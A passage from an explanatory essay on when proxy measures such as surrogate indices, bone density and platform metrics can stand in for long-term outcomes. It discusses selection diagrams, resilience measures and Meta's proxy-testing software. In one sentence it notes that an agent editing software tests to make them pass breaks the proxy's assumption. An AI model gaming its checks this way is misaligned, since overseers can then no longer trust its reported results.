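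The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that d is zero. And the link between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in both datasets, so that b carries over. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this last assumption as independence between a person's outcome and the dataset they belong to, given their early measurements and background.

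Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can't be tested in this set-up, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. The assumption could easily fail when the treatment is class size, since smaller classes may improve pupils' later earnings through skills that tests don't measure.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed participants for nine years, so the team could hide the long-term results and try to predict them. At the Riverside site, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all 36. The standard error also fell by 35%, from 1.06 to 0.69 percentage points, because the method ignores later changes in employment that the early measurements don't predict. That gain depends on the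 assumption that the treatment did not cause those later changes.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The six early quarters made up a sixth of the period they were used to predict, and all the sites ran versions of the same programme. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that researchers have checked on many treatments of one kind. Indices checked on job programmes would be a reasonable guide to the next job programme, but not to a cash grant.

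*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that unrecorded causes of both the early measurements and the later outcome can also make the index overestimate the benefit, even if the treatment's whole effect runs through the early measurements. On a platform, for example, people with more free time use the product more both now and next year. The index would attribute their later use to their early use, although getting busy people to click more won't give them more free time.

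Many platform experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop doubted the assumptions for this reason. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, various methods based on ordinary user records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations nevertheless reported that their indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results would have.

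The experts preferred to learn the link between short-run and long-run effects from past experiments that measured both. In the linear model, this method averages over the values of d in those experiments. It should work if the new change resembles the old ones, but not if it has a kind of side effect that none of them had. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to use the method well.

### When the outcome causes the proxy

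Proxies that are caused by the outcome need a different calculation. Chetty and Imai describe an experiment in India that paid farmers not to burn crop residue and used satellite images to judge whether they had complied. The surrogate index would give a biased answer because it treats the image as a step between the payment and the burning. Researchers should instead divide the effect on the satellite measure by the share of unburnt fields that it detects, which was about 53%. If payments raised the measured share of unburnt fields by 10 percentage points, the true rise would be about 19 points.

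This correction assumes that the payments affect the images only by changing how much farmers burn. The assumption would fail if, for example, farmers learned to burn when no satellite was overhead. Software tests are the same kind of proxy, because working code makes them pass. An agent that edits the tests violates the same assumption.

### Selection diagrams and bone density

In 2011 Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams to show when researchers can justifiably transport a relation, or use what they learned about it in one setting to draw conclusions about another. A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra markers that point to variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two settings. An unmarked variable responds to its causes the same way in both settings.

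Bone density has worked as a proxy for fracture risk with some drugs and failed with another. Osteoporosis weakens bones, and low bone density predicts fractures. Bisphosphonates slow the breakdown of bone. In a 1996 trial of one, alendronate, spinal density ended about 6% higher than on placebo, and 8% of women had new spinal fractures, compared with 15% on placebo.

Sodium fluoride, which stimulates the growth of new bone, raised density far more. In a four-year trial that Riggs and colleagues reported in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium with either fluoride or a placebo. Density in the lower spine rose by 35% on fluoride. Yet the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24.

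In the diagram below, the old setting is a trial of a bisphosphonate and the new one is a trial of another drug. S1 and S2 are the markers.

```
                 [S1]
                   |
                   v
drug --------> density ----------> fracture
  |                                   ^
  |                                   |
  +----------> brittleness -----------+
                   ^
                   |
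                 [S2]
```

S1 means that the new drug may change density by a different amount. This is harmless, because the new trial measures density. If S1 is the only marker, and no unrecorded cause affects both density and fractures, then

new fracture risk = Σ (share of patients at each density in the new trial) × (fracture risk at that density in the old trial).

Suppose the fracture risk on the old drug was 20% at low bone density and 10% at high density, and the new drug leaves 70% of patients with high density. The formula predicts a fracture risk of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13% on the new drug. If 16% of similar untreated patients have a fracture, the new drug looks useful.

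S2 means that the new drug may affect brittleness differently, in which case the old risks no longer apply. If the drug adds 5 percentage points to the risk at each density, the true risk is 18%, which is worse than no treatment. The density results would be the same with or without this added risk, so we can't use them to detect it.

The diagram therefore shows which assumption researchers need, but they must use knowledge of biology to decide whether to leave out S2. Leaving it out is reasonable for a slightly different bisphosphonate but was not for fluoride, which enters the mineral of new bone and can make it more brittle. The trial also measured density in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. It fell by 4%, a warning that fluoride was not strengthening the whole skeleton.

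### How well density predicts fractures across drugs

In 2020, Black and colleagues pooled individual data from 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants and compared each drug's effect on hip bone density with its effect on fractures. Differences in the effect on density explained 73% of the variation between trials in the effect on spinal fractures, 53% for fractures outside the spine and 41% for hip fractures. The hip-fracture figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, which would count as weak by the standard Kemp and Prasad report for cancer surrogates.

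The researchers also calculated that hip density would have to rise by about 1.4% over two years to make a reduction in spinal fractures almost certain, and by about 3.2% for hip fractures. As with Yin and colleagues' test, a small improvement in the proxy is not enough.

The trials covered several kinds of drug, including bisphosphonates, hormones and drugs that build bone, so their results are much stronger evidence than a correlation among untreated patients. But they did not include fluoride, the best-known case in which the proxy failed. The results support using bone density as a proxy when a drug resembles those tested, but they can't rule out that another drug would make bone both denser and more brittle.

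Regulators long made a similar distinction. American and European agencies accepted bone density as evidence for new doses or forms of a drug already shown to prevent fractures, but generally wanted fracture results for a new drug. In 2025 the FDA began to accept hip density for new osteoporosis drugs too. This makes trials much smaller and shorter, but smaller trials are less likely to detect rare harms. One drug in the pool, odanacatib, raised density and prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it in 2016 because it increased the risk of stroke. Density had correctly predicted the drug's effect on fractures but not its effect on strokes, which also matter to patients.

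### Incentives that lead to real improvement

People who know how they are scored can choose how to raise their score, so a designer must also predict which actions they will take. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt call a response gaming (a bypass, in the terms used here) if it changes the score without changing the outcome, and improvement if it changes the outcome too.

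"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that any general procedure for designing incentives that lead to improvement must also solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Suppose a lender knows that people with savings accounts repay more often, but not whether saving makes them more reliable. A procedure that could always tell the lender whether rewarding savings accounts would improve repayment would also reveal whether opening an account affects repayment. Designing such incentives is therefore at least as hard as finding out what causes what.

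The theorem means that no amount of data on who scores well and who repays can, in general, replace causal knowledge. For the same reason, Facebook could not have learned from existing comments alone whether rewarding comments would produce more friendly conversations or more arguments. Good incentives are still possible when the causal knowledge comes from another source. A lender could run an experiment, or a teacher could rely on the well-established fact that practice improves reading.

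### When a non-causal proxy predicts better

It might seem to follow that designers should use only measurements that cause the outcome. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show why this can be a mistake when some causes are unrecorded. In their main example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁ is unrecorded and every cause and noise term has a variance of 1. X has no effect on Y, but it carries information about the missing cause. The best prediction from C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X reduces this to 1.5.

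The table shows how the two formulas do if the setting then changes and nobody refits them.

| Change in the new setting | Error using C₂ only | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra variation in C₁ (variance 4) | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X (variance 4) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

X is very useful in the second row and harmful in the third, but C₂ and X have the same distribution in both. So no rule based only on the inputs can be right about whether to use X in both cases.

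Zuo and Wang's method learns from many past settings when to trust such proxies. On bicycle rental records, it had an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all the weather measurements. A method that kept only relationships that were stable from day to day found none, so it used no weather data and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible method, which adjusted every coefficient to the day, had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data about income, the gains were tiny.

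This is a good reason to keep non-causal proxies for forecasting, but not to optimise them. If someone raises X directly by 2, the forecast of Y rises by 1 but Y stays the same. If C₁ rises by 2 instead, X again rises by 2, but Y also rises by 2. A forecaster may reasonably assume that changes in X will mostly come from C₁, as they did in the past. A designer who rewards people for raising X can't assume this, because the reward gives them a reason to raise X in whatever way is easiest.

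### Feedback between the proxy and the target

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that selection diagrams usually describe one action and its effects, whereas optimisation is a repeated process in which each step depends on the results of the last. The talk compares this process to the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by adjusting the supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a proxy is useful as long as each proposed improvement in the proxy is matched by an improvement in the target, and the talk argues that this matching matters more than the correlation between them.

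For example, suppose a team raises its proxy by one point in each of four rounds, and the outcome changes by +1, +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2. Over the whole period, the proxy and the outcome have a high correlation of 0.86. But the last round made the outcome worse, and another like it probably would too. The team should look at how the outcome responded to the latest change.

This objection applies to fixed diagrams rather than to causal modelling, since the talk proposes dynamic causal models. A diagram can also represent feedback if it includes a separate copy of each variable for each round. In the linear model, b and d would then vary from round to round, and the team would need to keep estimating them.

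Feedback can make up for a poor understanding of the mechanism, but only if information about the outcome arrives in time. An engine's governor responds to changes in speed almost at once. A search engine can check within weeks whether people are coming back, and fix a bad change before most of them leave. Doctors could soon see that the drugs tested in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats, but only a large randomised trial could show that the drugs were killing people. An individual doctor treated far fewer patients and had no placebo group, and so could learn almost nothing about the drugs' effect on survival.

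## Estimating the risk of a break before outcomes are seen

Doctors and platforms often have to act before they see outcomes, and they can't check every condition that would make a proxy safe. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to estimate how likely a proxy is to mislead. Some methods use data from past experiments, and others simulate changes in the relation between proxy and outcome. They work best when a new treatment differs from earlier ones in familiar ways, and are much less reliable when it has a side effect that no earlier treatment had.

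### How often proxy and outcome agree

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, analysed 307 experiments on a commercial recommendation system. They judge a proxy by r, the correlation across experiments between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. If both effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then

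chance of the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 50% when r is 0, about 60% when r is 0.3 and about 80% when r is 0.8. The best proxy in the study, a weighted combination of three short-term measures, had an r of 0.302. A team that relied on its sign alone would be right only about 60% of the time.

That average includes many experiments with effects close to zero. A large effect on the proxy is better evidence that the outcome improves. Under the same model, if the measured effect on the proxy is z standard deviations above zero, the chance that the outcome improves is Φ(rz/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an effect of two standard deviations, the chance is 74% when r is 0.3 and over 99% when r is 0.8.

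Estimating r takes care, because chance differences between the groups affect both measurements. If the treatment group happens to contain keener users, both short-term and long-term activity will look better. In one artificial example, Tripuraneni and colleagues gave the true short-term and long-term effects a correlation of 0.2, then added noise with twice the variance and a correlation of 0.7. The raw results would then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53, for which the formula gives 68%. But noise in the proxy weakens its correlation with the true outcome, so the correct r is 0.2 / √(1 + 2) = 0.12, which gives 54%.

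The best proxy depends on an experiment's size. Larger experiments average out more noise, so they can use noisier measures that follow the outcome more closely. Small experiments need steadier measures.

### Experiments of a different class

The formula assumes that the effects in the next experiment come from the same distribution as those in earlier experiments. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no significant evidence against this assumption in their data, but warn that the method may do badly where conditions change a lot.

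Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where platform experts generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiment. A relation learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about ranking changes. It could also go out of date as the notification experiments changed.

In the experts' example, a team sends notifications every seven days to raise a seven-day measure. Suppose r was 0.8 in past ranking experiments, so the formula gives an 80% chance of agreement. If the notifications bring people back without making the product any better, r might be zero for this kind of change, and the true chance would be 50%. If they also annoy people so much that r is −0.5, the chance would be 33%. The team can't tell from the seven-day results which of these values of r is right.

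At least one expert thought broader measures could work across classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments that act through the same mechanisms, which requires the same kind of causal knowledge as drawing a selection diagram. They also think decision-makers can reasonably adjust an estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from the old ones.

### Simulating changes in the relation

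Drug researchers may have only one earlier trial that measured both proxy and outcome. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how much the relation in that trial would have to change before a new treatment that improves the proxy did harm. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit two curves to the earlier trial, showing the average outcome at each value of the proxy for treated and untreated patients.
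2. Add a random deviation to each curve.
3. Apply the altered curves to the proxy values in the new trial, which gives one possible effect on the outcome.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The researchers must choose a family of deviations. In the main version, σ² sets their typical size, and θ sets how far the proxy must move before the deviation changes much. A large θ shifts most of a curve up or down together, while a small θ makes the curve wavy. Other versions build the deviations from polynomials or sine and cosine waves.

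Hsiao and colleagues summarise the simulated effects with three measures:

- The resilience probability is the share of simulated effects that are harmful. Despite its name, a low value is good.
- The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects. With the 10th percentile, 90% of the effects are above the bound.
- The resilience set contains every choice of σ² and θ for which the bound is at least zero.

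The invented bone-density example from the previous section shows how they work. The old relation predicted a fracture risk of 13% on the new drug, compared with 16% without treatment, a benefit of 3 percentage points. Suppose the new drug may shift the risk by a random amount that is the same at every density and is zero on average.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
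|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1% | +1.7 points |
| 2 points | 7% | +0.4 points |
| 5 points | 27% | −3.4 points |

In the example, the resilience set is every standard deviation up to 3/1.28, or about 2.3 points. The drug actually added 5 points to the risk. An analyst who had chosen a standard deviation of 2 points would have put the chance of a shift that large at about 1 in 160.

An average shift of zero also means the relation is as likely to change in the drug's favour as against it. If biologists suspect a drug makes bone brittle, the analyst should assume a harmful shift on average. With an average harmful shift of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, the resilience probability rises from 7% to 31%.

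### Two HIV trials

Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two trials that each compared three HIV drugs with two. The proxy was the change in the count of CD4 immune cells over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The first trial provided both measurements for 830 patients, and the second provided only CD4 counts for 352.

With σ² = 1.25 and θ = 2, the resilience probability was 1.4% (7 of 500 simulations) and the resilience bound was 0.41. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that the risk of a surrogate paradox may be low. But they chose σ² and θ themselves, and the bound is negative when both are set to 5.

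If the simulated effects are normally distributed, the published probability of 1.4% and bound of 0.41 imply an average effect of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The bound would reach zero at a standard deviation of about 0.76, so with θ unchanged, σ² could be roughly three times as large before the conclusion changed.

The example can't show whether the risk was low, because the second trial had no virus measurements to compare with the prediction. The amount of virus is itself a proxy for illness and death.

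### Learning the size of the changes from many trials

With several earlier trials, researchers can estimate how much the relation varies instead of choosing a value. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) fit σ², θ and the average curves to all the earlier trials together.

The estimated probability of harm can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. In one simulation with ten earlier trials, the true probability was 7.8%. The method estimated 8.2% on average with flexible curves, but 84% with straight lines.

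Hsiao and Parast also tried the method on schizophrenia trials that compared risperidone and haloperidol. They grouped the patients by psychiatrist and analyzed each of the 28 groups as a separate study. The proxy was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was improvement on a 30-item scale that takes longer to complete.

They held back two psychiatrists' results. For one, risperidone had looked better on the short scale but worse on the long one, and the method estimated a 15% probability of harm. For the other, risperidone had looked better on both, and the estimate was 2%. The method correctly gave the first psychiatrist the higher risk, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the result is very weak evidence that it can tell the two cases apart. Some psychiatrists had as few as six patients on each drug, so the apparent paradox could itself be due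 to chance.

All 28 psychiatrists also compared the same two drugs. Differences between the psychiatrists' results may show how the relation between proxy and outcome varies with the patients and the rater, but not how it would change for a drug that works differently.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use the proxy's past errors more directly. For each past experiment, they subtract the measured effect on the outcome from the effect that the proxy predicted. They then calculate the average error, ρ, and the variance of the errors beyond what sampling noise explains, γ². If s is the standard error of a new proxy estimate, the adjusted 95% interval is

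proxy estimate − ρ ± 1.96 × √(s² + γ²).

Suppose a proxy predicts a benefit of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. The ordinary interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6. If ρ is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the adjusted interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so the treatment might do harm. A larger experiment would reduce the standard error but not γ.

In a collection of long-term experiments, the unadjusted intervals overlapped the interval for the real outcome 68% of the time, and the adjusted intervals always did. But overlap is a lenient test because wide intervals overlap easily, and the adjusted intervals were on average 2.9 times as wide as those for the real outcome, compared with 1.2 times for the unadjusted ones. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for a drastic change unlike any in the past experiments.

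### Guarding against the worst case

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* addresses a different uncertainty: whether a treatment improves the proxy and the outcome in the same patients. A trial can show that the treatment improves both on average, but it can't show whether the same patients benefit on both, because each patient is observed either with the treatment or without it.

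For each of a range of possible answers, the method calculates how well a patient's change in the proxy would predict their change in the outcome. It then chooses the conversion factor from proxy to outcome that does best in the worst case. If no factor is sure to do better than ignoring the proxy, the method sets the factor to zero.

The paper's example uses an 18-month change in kidney function as a proxy for the change over two years. The researchers learned a conversion factor from each of three trials and used it to predict the benefit in a fourth, where the measured benefit was 1.66 with a standard error of 0.72. They compared their method with an older one that assumes a patient's results with and without treatment are independent.

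| Trial that supplied the factor | Patients | Benefit predicted by the worst-case method | Benefit predicted by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

With ALTITUDE, the worst-case method avoided a prediction that was far too high and had a standard error of 8.4. But it did so by giving the proxy no weight, so it missed the benefit altogether, which the researchers accept as a consequence of caution.

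More importantly, the method assumes that patients with the same age, sex and initial kidney function would have the same pattern of proxies and outcomes in both trials. It therefore allows for an input shift but not for a mechanism change. The assumption is doubtful even in this example, because the fourth trial tested a very-low-protein diet, while two of the other three tested drugs. The worst case is the worst only within the chosen range, which does not include a new side effect like the one in CAST.

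### Who chooses the range

In all these methods, someone must decide how much change to allow. Hsiao and colleagues set the amount by hand because they did not see how to estimate both σ² and θ from a single earlier trial. Hsiao and Parast use past trials to set it, but must still decide which trials are relevant. In the worst-case method, the analyst chooses a range they consider scientifically plausible, and the default is very broad.

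For a new kind of treatment, a narrower range has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works, and experts can be wrong about that. Before CAST, most experts would probably have chosen a range that excluded the harm the trial found.

They could still have calculated the threshold at which the side effect would cancel the benefit, about one provoked death per 100 patients a year. The resilience set provides the same sort of threshold, which makes it more useful than a single resilience probability, which looks like a forecast but depends on the chosen σ² and θ. Readers who disagree with the analyst about what is plausible can compare their own view with the set.

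The choice can also be self-serving. A company that wants approval for a drug, or a team that wants to launch a feature, has a reason to prefer a narrow range. Regulators or reviewers could reduce this problem by fixing the range before anyone sees the proxy results.

### How Meta tests its proxies

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that Meta uses to compare proxies with past outcomes. The software checks whether the cases with known outcomes represent the whole population, whether the proxy is accurate for individuals, and whether it gives the right overall estimate. It also tests whether the relation between proxy and outcome is stable across settings, such as experiments, regions or periods.

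The stability test fits a line to a set of past experiments to predict the effect on the outcome from the effect on the proxy. It then checks whether the experiments are further from the line than sampling noise would explain, and how well each experiment can be predicted from the others. The software warns that the result is unreliable if there are fewer than five settings.

A Meta team wanted to know how its experiments affected nonpayment, which takes at least 60 days to become clear. It used a model to predict nonpayment immediately and tested the predictions on 27 experimental arms from 22 past experiments. Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but says their relative sizes and the conclusions are unchanged.

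The proxy and the outcome agreed in direction in 23 of the 27 arms, or 85%. The proxy explained 82% of the variation in the outcome, an r of about 0.91. For that r, the sign-agreement formula gives 86%, which is consistent with the observed 85%. But with only 27 arms, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to 95%.

The test showed no sign that the relation varied between experiments, although moderate differences could go undetected in 27 noisy results. Predictions for arms left out of the calculation were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error. Meta therefore uses the proxy in about 300 experiments a year to decide whether an effect is good or bad, and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise estimate of the effect's size.

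In two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe, Meta rejected every candidate proxy. One application measured advertisement quality, and the rejection stopped a team from training a personalisation model on biased data. The other estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but mostly ones that someone had already flagged. Scams made up 31.9% of this sample, but an estimated 3.0% after the team reweighted it to match the whole platform. After this reweighting, the three candidate proxies detected only 17 to 32% of scams.

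The scam proxies failed because the labels were unrepresentative and detection was poor. The team did not run the stability test on them. The rejections are good evidence that checking proxies can prevent mistakes, but not that the software can foresee a mechanism change.

Darmon and colleagues state that the software tests statistical agreement rather than causal mechanisms. Suppose a team found a change that lowered the nonpayment model's risk estimates without making customers more likely to pay. The proxy would improve through a bypass, and the 27 past arms would not reveal the problem if none of them had included such a change. The residual test for AI judges could detect it because that test uses some outcomes from the new policy, but here those outcomes would take at least 60 days.
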